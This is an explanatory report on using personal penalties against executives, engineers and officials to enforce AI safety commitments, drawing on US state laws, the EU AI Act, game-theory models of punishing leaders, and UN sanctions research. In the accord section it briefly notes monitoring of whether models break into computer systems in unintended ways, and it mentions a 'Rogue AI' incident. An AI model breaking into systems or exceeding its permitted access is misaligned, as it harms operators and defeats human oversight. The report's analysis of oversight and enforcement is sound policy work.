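# Personal penalties on individuals as a way to enforce AI safety commitments

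## Whom the penalties would reach and which AI commitments they would enforce

A personal penalty is a punishment that a government, court or employer imposes on a named individual for breaking a rule or an agreement. It can be a frozen bank account, a travel ban, a fine, lost pay, a ban from office or a prison sentence. An entity penalty falls on a company or other organization as a whole and is usually a fine. Both are common outside technology. For example, financial regulators fine banks and bar individual bankers from the industry.

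Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have promised to limit the dangers of their products. Some governments now punish violations of those promises, but nearly all of the penalties fall on the company. Supporters of personal penalties think that threatening the people who make the decisions would work better. The usual objection is that those people, or their companies or governments, might leave the arrangement instead of complying.

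A safety commitment is any promise or duty to limit AI risk. The four main kinds are a company's own framework, a joint pledge by several companies, a statute and a treaty.

### The people and the penalties

Personal penalties could reach government officials, company executives, or the engineers and researchers who build the models. An official helps decide whether a state keeps to a treaty. Foreign courts can rarely try a serving official, so foreign governments tend to use sanctions, which need no trial. Once a government lists a person, banks under its jurisdiction must freeze that person's accounts. An executive approves a training run or a release and can usually delay it. An engineer may well learn of a failed safety test before anyone senior does, but seldom makes the final decision on what the company releases.

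| Penalty | Who imposes it | Whom it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | A national sanctions authority (in the US, the Treasury), the Council of the EU or the UN Security Council | Foreign officials, sometimes scientists and businesspeople |
| Travel ban | The same bodies, or a country's visa authorities | The same people |
| Fine | A court or regulator | Executives, less often staff |
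| Lost pay | The employer, sometimes because a regulator requires it | Executives and staff |
| Ban from office or profession | A court, regulator or licensing body | Executives and licensed professionals |
| Prison | A criminal court, after a conviction | Anyone the court can get hold of |

A board can already withhold a bonus over a safety failure, and ordinary criminal law applies to AI staff. But a fine or ban specifically for breaking an AI safety commitment would generally need a statute or an agreement that provides for it.

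### Frameworks and joint pledges

Most AI safety commitments began as documents that companies wrote for themselves. In a frontier AI framework, a developer describes how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, what results would count as a warning and how it would respond. Breaking the framework carries no penalty of its own, though a regulator might sue over a false public statement under general laws against deception, and a board might discipline an executive. The company can also change the framework itself.

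Joint pledges add publicity but little other enforcement. Fifteen companies gave voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary. It asks developers to submit models for government review 30 days before release, while an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

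The most prominent joint pledge is now the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. (Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Six executives signed it: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

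Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's main terms. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time.

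The accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

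The accord now has deadlines, which the White House announced after officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Deadlines make a failure easier to spot, but CNA's account mentions no consequence for missing one.

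This commitment is the most personal in form, because six people put their own names to it in front of cameras, but every duty in it belongs to a company. If Google never hires an auditor, Pichai will have broken a public promise but will not be personally liable to anyone.

### Statutes

Three American states have gone further. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the same year. The laws follow one template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million.

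Section 22757.15 of the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), makes four failures punishable. A large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it

- fails to publish or send in a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework,
- fails to report a critical safety incident, or
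- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

Under the last item, a large developer that violates the framework it was required to publish also breaks the law. However, a developer may modify its framework, and so weaken its commitments without penalty, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must still address certain topics, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but the developer largely decides how strict it is.

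New York's law penalizes the same failures but sets higher maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois copied the New York amounts and added a duty, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this duty the most significant difference between the three laws. California also moved toward outside audits in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills to create a pathway for them and a registry of AI auditors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*.

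None of the three laws has a penalty specifically for executives or engineers, and the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. The closest thing to a personal penalty is a minor disclosure provision. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a state office to penalize "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement or who submits false information in one, and it defines "person" to include an individual. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a nearly identical clause with the same daily amount.

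Read literally, those clauses could apply to an individual. But the duty to file belongs to the developer, and in any ordinary sense the company develops and operates the model, so the company would almost certainly pay the penalty. A court might disagree. Even then, the provisions include no prison terms or employment bans.

Private citizens can't enforce the fines either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits and that California reserves the civil penalties for its attorney general. Employees in California can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. These laws therefore treat people who work on safety as witnesses to protect rather than as possible defendants.

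The European Union's AI Act also punishes the organization, and much more heavily. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Under the Act's timetable, this power began on 2 August 2026. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, but an individual would rarely train and market such a model alone, and Article 101 contains no fine for a provider's managers.

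Personal penalties would have the least to enforce among treaties, because no treaty in force both limits the training of frontier models and punishes a state or a person for breaking the limit. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding on the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no fines, and states carry it out through their own legislation and report to one another.

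### The fines beside a developer's revenue

A fine deters a company only if it is large relative to what the company gains from the breach. Nobody outside the company knows that gain, but revenue gives a sense of scale. The table uses a company that only just counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of $500 million, and Google's parent Alphabet, which reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024 and has grown since.

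| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Share of a $500 million revenue | Time Alphabet took to earn it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 90 seconds |
| New York RAISE Act | $3 million (repeat violation) | 0.6% | 4.5 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | $3 million (repeat violation) | 0.6% | 4.5 minutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or more | 11 days |

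The American limits apply per violation, so a company that broke the rules many times could owe more than the table shows. The fines punish failures to disclose, report or keep a promise, and a company may still owe damages for actual harm because all three states left other legal duties in place. The fines are small compared with the harm the laws address. The state laws define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident, while California can collect at most $1 million per violation.

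Legislators had first proposed higher maximum penalties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that SB 53's maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's original maximums as $10 million and $30 million, and the governor had pressed for much lower ones. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest". The cut made almost no difference to the largest developers, since Alphabet would have earned $30 million in about 45 minutes, but it mattered to smaller ones, for whom that sum could have been 6 percent of a year's revenue.

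Some people want penalties to reach individuals partly because a company can treat a $1 million fine as part of the cost of releasing a model early, and its shareholders pay. The executive who made the decision would feel a fine of that size far more, and nobody else can serve a prison sentence for them. Representative Ro Khanna of California said in September 2026 that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction", and some bills from 2026 would imprison individuals.

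However, the small size of the American fines is also a reason to raise them. The EU ties its maximum fine to turnover, which makes it thousands of times larger than the American ones for a company of Alphabet's size, without penalizing individual employees. Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, which would make the company pay for the harm its product causes. Comparing the American fines with revenue therefore shows that they are weak, but not whether personal penalties are the right remedy. The better argument for personal penalties is that even a very large company fine may not affect the person who chose to take the risk.

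### Three ways of leaving

Any penalty, personal or not, gives its target a reason to withdraw from the arrangement that imposes it. States, companies and individuals have different ways of withdrawing.

A state can quit a treaty, as North Korea did when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A company can drop a pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. It can also leave a jurisdiction. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer that kept its models out of the state entirely would have no obligations under the Act. Developers are unlikely to do this at present because they would give up a very large market to avoid a very small fine, but they might if their chief executives faced prison.

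Engineers who face personal penalties can leave their jobs or the whole field, and those who leave may be the ones most worried about safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 in protest at what he saw as a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wasn't escaping a penalty, but personal penalties could give more people with his concerns a reason to leave.

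## Why punishing a leader can hold an agreement together

Withdrawal would be less of a worry if a penalty gave the people around its target a reason to replace that person and stay in the agreement. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), the political scientists McGillivray and Smith described such a punishment for the leaders of states. If a country breaks an agreement, its partner refuses to cooperate with the leader responsible until someone else takes office. They called this agent-specific punishment because it targets the agent (the leader) and spares the principals (the citizens) once they replace the leader.

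Governments often say that their quarrel is with a leader rather than a country. When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, President Clinton said that the United States had "no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia", only with its leadership. The Gulf states' treatment of Jordan is a clearer example. They cut economic ties after the Gulf War because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, although there was little sign that Abdullah would change his father's policies.

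### The ordinary threat

McGillivray and Smith started from the prisoners' dilemma, a standard model of agreements that no court can enforce. Two countries promise each other, for instance, not to build a certain weapon. In each round, each country either keeps the promise or cheats, and its payoff depends on both countries' choices.

| The country | Its partner | Payoff | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
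| Cheats | Keeps the promise | T (temptation) | 4 |
| Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise | R (reward) | 3 |
| Cheats | Cheats | P (punishment) | 2 |
| Keeps the promise | Cheats | S (sucker's payoff) | 1 |

If the countries meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 2 instead of 1 if the other also cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 2, when they could have had 3 by complying.

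If two parties meet repeatedly, each can make its future cooperation depend on how the other has behaved. Whether this works depends on their patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, so someone with a δ of 0.7 values a dollar next round at 70 cents today.

The harshest threat a country can make in this game is the grim trigger, which means cooperating until either side cheats and then never cooperating again. A country that always keeps its promise receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A country that cheats receives T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

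δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the example, this is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 1/2. If the countries are less patient than that, no threat to withhold cooperation will stop them from cheating.

The grim trigger is also fragile, because one mistaken accusation ends cooperation forever. And once the punishment has begun, both countries would gain by agreeing to forget the breach, so a country thinking of cheating may not believe the threat.

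### Blaming the leader

McGillivray and Smith then have a leader choose for each country. The leader gets the same payoffs as the citizens, plus a benefit Ψ (psi) for every round in office. After each round, the citizens see what happened and can replace their leader at a one-time cost K. K is fairly low in a democracy but can be high in a dictatorship, where removing the leader may take a civil war.

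Leaders now cooperate unless one of the two current leaders has cheated before. Cheating here means breaking the promise while the partner keeps it, so a leader who stops cooperating to punish a cheater has not cheated. Citizens replace a leader who has cheated, and the partner starts afresh with the successor.

Suppose the citizens keep a leader who has cheated. They get P in every future round, whereas a new leader would bring them R. The difference begins in the next round and never stops, so it is worth (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) today. They will replace the leader if

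K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ)

With a δ of 0.6, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The citizens would accept a loss of up to 1.5 times what they gain from a single round of cooperation to remove a leader who cheated. If removal meant a larger loss, they would keep the leader.

The leader can foresee all this. Keeping the promise is worth (R + Ψ)/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T + Ψ now, but the leader then loses the job and lives as an ordinary citizen while a successor restores cooperation, which is worth δR/(1 − δ). The leader therefore keeps the promise when

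δ ≥ (T − R)/(T + Ψ − R)

If Ψ is 10, the threshold falls from 1/2 to about 0.09 (1/11). Leaders who care a lot about their jobs will keep agreements that their countries would otherwise break.

However, the most that citizens would give up to remove a leader also falls as citizens become less patient. The table applies both formulas to the same example.

| Patience (δ) | Does the ordinary grim trigger work? | Does agent-specific punishment work if Ψ = 10? | Highest K at which it works |
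|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | No | Only just | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | No | Yes | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 9 |

At a patience of 1/11, citizens would replace a cheating leader only if they lost no more than a tenth of one round's gain by doing so. The headline figure of 1/11 therefore applies only where citizens lose almost nothing by replacing a leader.

Agent-specific punishment deters cheating better than ordinary punishment only if Ψ is greater than R − P, and R − P is 1 in the example. McGillivray and Smith think politicians generally meet this condition, since few would give up power to save a trade agreement. The extra deterrence helps most when cheating becomes unusually attractive. If T jumps to 10 for one round, the grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.875, while agent-specific punishment with a Ψ of 10 requires a δ of about 0.41, as long as K is low enough.

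If K is less than T − R, citizens would be best off if their leader cheated, because they could collect the temptation payoff, dismiss the leader and go back to cooperating. The leader won't cheat, even though the citizens would benefit, because they would then dismiss the leader. Citizens might promise to compensate the leader for the lost job, but McGillivray and Smith reply that other countries would then expect to be cheated and would refuse to cooperate in the first place.

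### Why both leaders must be removable

Agent-specific punishment is more believable than permanently ending cooperation because the two countries can end the punishment without forgiving the breach. The partner can resume cooperation with a successor and still show later leaders that those who cheat lose their jobs. Until then, the partner has no reason to cooperate because it expects the leader who cheated to keep cheating.

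The advantage disappears if either leader is hard to remove. A leader whose K is above the limit can cheat and stay in office, so the only deterrent left is the ordinary loss of future cooperation. Even if the other leader is easy to remove, they won't keep a promise to someone who is likely to break theirs, so the threshold for the pair goes back to 1/2. In this model, a democracy's elections therefore don't help sustain an agreement with a dictatorship.

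When a leader is secure in office, partners have to rely on that person's character. *Punishing the Prince* (McGillivray and Smith, 2008) shows this with a model of government debt in which lenders cut off a leader who defaults but will lend to a successor. In its worked example, a secure leader who sees no value in repaying for its own sake pays 9.2 percent interest, while an equally secure leader with a strong wish to repay pays 0.17 percent. If citizens can remove leaders easily, the risk of default is close to zero for both kinds of leader. These rates are calculated, not observed, but they show how being able to remove leaders easily can replace the need to trust them.

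### How this differs from a fine or prison

A country that uses agent-specific punishment only stops cooperating, so it needs no court and no access to the leader's bank account. The citizens suffer first, and the leader suffers an additional loss only if they respond by replacing him. A fine or a prison sentence hurts the leader directly, whatever the citizens think, but gives them no particular reason to replace him.

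Agent-specific punishment ends when the leader leaves office, which is often when prosecution becomes possible. A leader who expects prison after leaving office has another reason to stay in power. In the model, this strengthens deterrence because it makes office more valuable, but such a leader would probably also fight harder against removal, which would raise K.

Punishing a leader can also lead to violent conflict at home. In the model in *Leader-contingent sanctions as a cause of violent political conflict* (2024), a foreign state imposes sanctions that it will lift if the leader falls. The sanctions make rebellion more rewarding for the opposition and leave the government with less money to buy off its opponents. Even a government that could still afford a settlement may choose to fight, because the settlement is now worth less to it. Rulers can also prepare for sanctions. In the model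 in *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (2026), a ruler decides how much power to delegate to the elites whom foreign governments target, and a ruler who fears a coup may delegate less.

### What happened when researchers tested it

For their book, McGillivray and Smith ran experiments at New York University to test whether people blame leaders rather than groups. Two teams of three played the prisoners' dilemma for at least 40 rounds. On each team, a leader made the choices, and every fourth round a voter could pay to replace the leader with a challenger. The players sat at screened computers and did not know who was on which team.

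The players did treat a new leader as a fresh start. When one team had cheated the other in the previous round and kept its leader, the cheated team's leader defected 52 percent of the time, according to a statistical model fitted to the results, compared with 28 percent when the cheating team had replaced its leader. After both teams had defected, a new leader on the other side lowered the chance of another defection from 92 to 78 percent. But a new leader also made existing cooperation less likely to continue. After both teams had cooperated, a leader defected 8 percent of the time if neither team had changed leaders and 29 percent if the other team had.

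Voters were also less likely to replace a leader when removal cost more. In rounds where the teams had failed to cooperate and voters could replace a leader, voters did so 48 percent of the time when it cost 5 cents, 37 percent at 20 cents and 16 percent at $2. However, only 11 pairs of teams played this version of the game, and only two of those pairs faced the $2 cost.

Voters dismissed leaders when cooperation had failed, but McGillivray and Smith found no significant evidence that these voters singled out the leader who had cheated, which fits the theory poorly. Leaders whose teams had been cheated also risked dismissal. This weakens the deterrent, because a leader who might lose the job for someone else's cheating gains less by staying honest.

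Outside the laboratory, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) examined pairs of countries whose trade had fallen far below its historical level. Trade tended to recover after an autocracy changed leaders, while a new leader in a democracy made much less difference. *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (McGillivray and Stam, 2004) found a similar pattern in 47 cases of sanctions. The end of sanctions was strongly related to a change of leader in a non-democracy, whether that country had imposed the sanctions or was their target, but was unrelated to a change of leader in a democracy.

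The theory predicts the most cooperation between democracies, yet the effect shows up in autocracies. McGillivray and Smith argue that democratic leaders rarely cheat because they would lose office, leaving their successors few broken relationships to repair. They did find that trade collapsed less often between pairs of democracies. But democracies may trade steadily for many other reasons, and nobody can directly observe the breaches that a threat prevented. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that new leaders get a fresh start than for the claim that fear of dismissal keeps leaders honest.

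A change of policy could instead explain the fresh start, since new autocrats often change policy and a foreign government may lift sanctions if it likes the new one. Jordan fits McGillivray and Smith's account better, because the Gulf states returned without waiting for a new policy. Cuba fits it worse. Under a 1996 American law, a transitional Cuban government would have to exclude Fidel and Raúl Castro, but the law also demanded political changes, and the embargo remained after both men had given up their posts. Citizens who doubt that punishment will end with their leader have little reason to replace that leader.

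A change of leader also makes trade disputes at the World Trade Organization more likely, especially in an autocracy, according to *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes* (Rosendorff and Smith, 2015).

### Applying the model to AI companies

McGillivray and Smith write that their theory applies to firms as much as to nations. In an AI company, the chief executive would be the agent, and the board and shareholders would be the principals. Several frontier developers could, for example, agree on safety tests and each refuse to cooperate with any chief executive who broke the agreement.

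To punish a rival for breaking an agreement, companies would first need something to withhold. In the prisoners' dilemma, players punish cheating by cheating in return. Companies that did this would respond to a rival's skipped safety tests by skipping their own, and the public would bear the risk. Withholding chips, cloud computing or government contracts would be safer. Nvidia, whose chief executive signed the White House accord, sells many of those chips. But competitors who jointly refuse to deal with a rival may be breaking antitrust law, so a government would probably have to authorize the refusal or impose it.

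The model also has a single leader who makes every decision. McGillivray and Smith left cases where a cabinet or a bureaucracy shares the responsibility to later research. At an AI company, a release may involve researchers, a safety team, several executives and the board. An agreement could name one responsible person in advance, though the White House accord does not.

Breaches would often be hard to see. The players in the model learn what their partner did after every round. Outsiders can see that a company has released an AI system, but they can't see a skipped test or a secret training run. The accord's auditors would help, except that they report to a committee of the company's own board, so the other signatories might never hear of a problem. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, which adds noise to the model, citizens remove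 leaders who are "caught cheating", so an executive whose breaches nobody detects would have little to fear.

AI agreements face another difficulty that the original model doesn't include. In that model, a leader who cheats gains for one round, but a company that trains a forbidden AI model still has it after the chief executive leaves. Shareholders might gladly lose an executive in exchange for a lead over their competitors. Citizens face the same temptation when K is low, though they have less to gain. Before resuming cooperation, the other companies would have to insist that the company delete the AI model, or at least stop using it.

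Severance pay would weaken the threat further. Suppose a dismissed executive kept nine-tenths of the benefits of office through severance pay and retained shares. In the example above, Ψ would in effect fall from 10 to 1, and the threshold would rise from 1/11 back to 1/2. Such an agreement would need a rule that executives forfeit this compensation after a breach.

### Sam Altman and the cost of removing a chief executive

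OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company. Four of the six directors were enough to remove him, and Microsoft had no vote despite having committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, so K was formally close to zero.

In practice, K was very large when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, fell through. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. K includes everything a company loses after dismissing its leader, so it depends on more than the legal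 rules about who may dismiss them.

The episode is an imperfect test of the theory because no outside partner was punishing OpenAI for breaking an agreement. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but the board had not accused him of breaching a safety commitment when it dismissed him. In McGillivray and Smith's model, the partner penalizes the other side for keeping its leader, whereas Microsoft made removing Altman damaging to OpenAI by offering to hire him and his staff. Companies that wanted to use agent-specific punishment would have to promise not to hire the executive they were punishing, and perhaps not to recruit the staff who followed.

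Founder control can make removal harder still. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't outvote him, and he is in effect both the agent and the principal. At Google's parent, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes and could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, fairly easily. But if they had wanted the breach themselves, they would give his successor the same instructions.

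A regulator with the power to ban an executive from office would not need the board's consent. However, a banned founder who kept his shares could still choose the next chief executive, and the other parties to the agreement would have little reason to trust that person more than the founder.

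## Sanctions and indictments against named officials and weapons scientists

A government that wants to punish a foreign official or engineer for helping to break an agreement usually puts that person on a sanctions list, a step called designation. Since 2006 the United Nations, the United States and the European Union have designated several hundred people over nuclear and chemical weapons, many of them scientists and technicians. No AI agreement has such a list yet, so these weapons sanctions are the best guide to how one might work.

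### From a file of evidence to a frozen account

Officials first compile a file on the person from intelligence, public records and tips. Campaign groups also submit names, as REDRESS's *Evaluating Targeted Sanctions* (2023) describes. In 2019 the US sanctioned Iranians linked to nuclear weapons research, whose names appeared to come from documents Israel had seized a year earlier, according to Stone's *New U.S. Sanctions Put Spotlight on Iranian Research Institute* (2019). The US Treasury needs only "reason to believe" that someone meets the criteria in an executive order, not proof of a crime, and it can keep part of the file secret.

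What happens next depends on who is doing the listing.

| | United Nations | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Security Council or a committee of its 15 members, usually by consensus | The Council of the EU, unanimously | The Treasury or State Department |
| What the person can see | A short summary of reasons | A statement of reasons and, on request, the evidence | A public notice and, on request, the unclassified part of the file |
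| Where the person can object | An Ombudsperson for one list, a "focal point" for the others | The EU's General Court | The Treasury, then a federal court |

After a government lists someone, banks do most of the enforcement. They check the published name, birth date and passport number against their customer records and block the accounts of anyone who matches. The owner keeps legal title to the money but can't move or spend it without a license. A US listing covers property in the United States or under the control of Americans, and it bars Americans from most dealings with the person. It also applies to any company in which listed people together own at least half.

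Visa offices and border officers enforce a travel ban by turning away the people it names. A country must still admit its own citizens, so the ban confines people mainly to their own country and countries friendly to it.

Third parties can add a great deal to the penalty. Under "secondary sanctions", the US threatens to punish foreigners who deal with a listed person. In a 2019 briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials on Iran* (2019), American officials warned that any foreign bank that knowingly handled a significant transaction for the listed Iranians could itself be sanctioned. They also expected universities and conference organizers to exclude the listed Iranians.

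How much these penalties hurt depends on what the person has abroad. Britain froze more than £18 billion of assets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Roman Abramovich, whom it sanctioned that March, sold Chelsea Football Club for £2.5 billion. A chemist on a Syrian state salary may have had no foreign assets to freeze. Senior people at American and European AI companies have a lot to lose, as Abramovich did, since many hold valuable shares, travel often and work with colleagues abroad. A researcher in a Chinese military laboratory might have much less at stake.

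A listed person can ask to be removed by showing that the government made a mistake or that the grounds for listing them no longer apply. According to REDRESS, removals are fairly rare.

### Kadi and the right to answer the evidence

The most important legal challenge to this system came from Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. A UN committee listed him in October 2001 on suspicion of financing al-Qaeda, which he denied. The EU froze his assets because the UN required it, and neither showed him the evidence.

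On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi. The judges held that the EU had violated his rights to be heard and to effective judicial review, because neither he nor a court could test an accusation that the EU hadn't explained. They rejected the argument that a UN listing was beyond their review. The EU had three months to fix the problem, so it sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on the list. An EU court struck down that listing too in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2013.

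The judgments created a problem for the Security Council, which relies on national banks to enforce its lists, because European courts could now stop European banks from doing so. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information, talks to the person seeking removal and reports to the committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep the name on the list or a member refers the case to the Council. Most petitions the office has completed have ended in removal, including Kadi's in October 2012.

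However, the Ombudsperson handles only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Someone the UN lists over a nuclear program can apply only to the focal point, which passes requests to governments and makes no recommendation of its own. The Ombudsperson also isn't a court and may not get to see secret evidence.

The same problem would arise with AI, because evidence of a secret training run would often come from an intelligence agency or an informant inside the company, and the government holding it might refuse to show it to the accused. Countries with strong courts could then be unable to enforce a list they had promised to enforce.

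### How often UN sanctions worked

The largest study of UN targeted sanctions came from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners that worked from 2009 to 2016, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*. The group divided the sanctions on each country into episodes, starting a new one whenever the Security Council significantly changed the form or purpose of the sanctions. The final database divides 23 country sanctions regimes into 63 episodes, so sanctions on one country can count as a failure in one period and a success in another.

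The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) separated three purposes of sanctions: to coerce the target into changing its behavior, to constrain it by making forbidden activities harder, and to signal that it has broken a norm. Each purpose received two scores. The first rated the outcome from 1 to 5. For coercion, 1 meant that the target hadn't significantly changed its behavior and 5 that it had met all the Security Council's principal objectives. The second rated the contribution of UN sanctions from 0, where they had made things worse, to 5, where they were the most important single factor. An episode counted as effective only if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. If a government gave in mainly because it was losing a war, the outcome might score 5 and the contribution 2, so the sanctions would count as ineffective.

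| Purpose | Effective in the first results (2012, 56 episodes) | Effective in the later results |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |

The first column comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) and the second from Biersteker and van Bergeijk in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*. Coercion has the lowest figure in both. The other two figures fell by more than a third from the first column to the second, which suggests that they depend heavily on which episodes the researchers included and how they scored each one.

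The signaling figure also doesn't measure deterrence. A signal counted as effective if it stated a norm clearly and left the target strongly stigmatized, even if nobody behaved differently as a result. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird, 2023) uses "signal" for sending a message and "shape" for changing how people who aren't on the list weigh the pros and cons of their actions. Penalties under an AI agreement would mainly be meant to shape behavior in this sense, which the Consortium's percentages don't measure.

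The 10 percent figure is not the success rate of personal penalties, because the episodes mixed asset freezes and travel bans on individuals with wider measures such as arms embargoes and bans on trading diamonds. In all 56 of the early episodes, governments also used diplomacy, force or other means besides UN sanctions.

In a literature review, *Imposing Sanctions on Individuals*, Lucas (2022) found a consensus that individual and targeted sanctions have little power to force major policy changes and achieve their overall goals less often than broad sanctions. Some evidence suggested that more narrowly targeted sanctions have less impact. Lucas also found that sanctions on individuals can limit a target's resources and ability to act, especially in combination with other measures. Part of the gap in success rates may arise because governments often sanction a few individuals when they want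 to show disapproval with little effort, in cases where they wouldn't have achieved much anyway.

Few quantitative studies isolate the effect of sanctions on individuals. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema came close in *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), which compared Russian companies under Western sanctions with similar unsanctioned companies. The sanctioned companies lost revenue, assets and staff by comparison, but those that the Russian government considered strategic did better than the other sanctioned companies. Ahn and Ludema concluded that the government had shielded them. A government could also shield its leading AI researchers by replacing their frozen savings.

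Sanctioned people may also lose money without changing their behavior. REDRESS examined seven sets of sanctions listings over human rights abuses and corruption and found limited evidence of genuine, lasting changes in personal behavior. One of its more hopeful examples is Nicaragua, which freed more than 200 political prisoners in February 2023 after the US had listed members of the ruling circle. But the US had also sanctioned parts of the country's economy.

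Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, because targets that take the threat seriously give in beforehand. Studies of imposed sanctions therefore miss these successes and disproportionately cover stubborn targets. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also found that targets comply more readily with narrow demands, such as handing over a suspect, than with vague ones, so "submit this model for testing by March" would be a better demand than "develop AI responsibly".

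### Iran's nuclear managers

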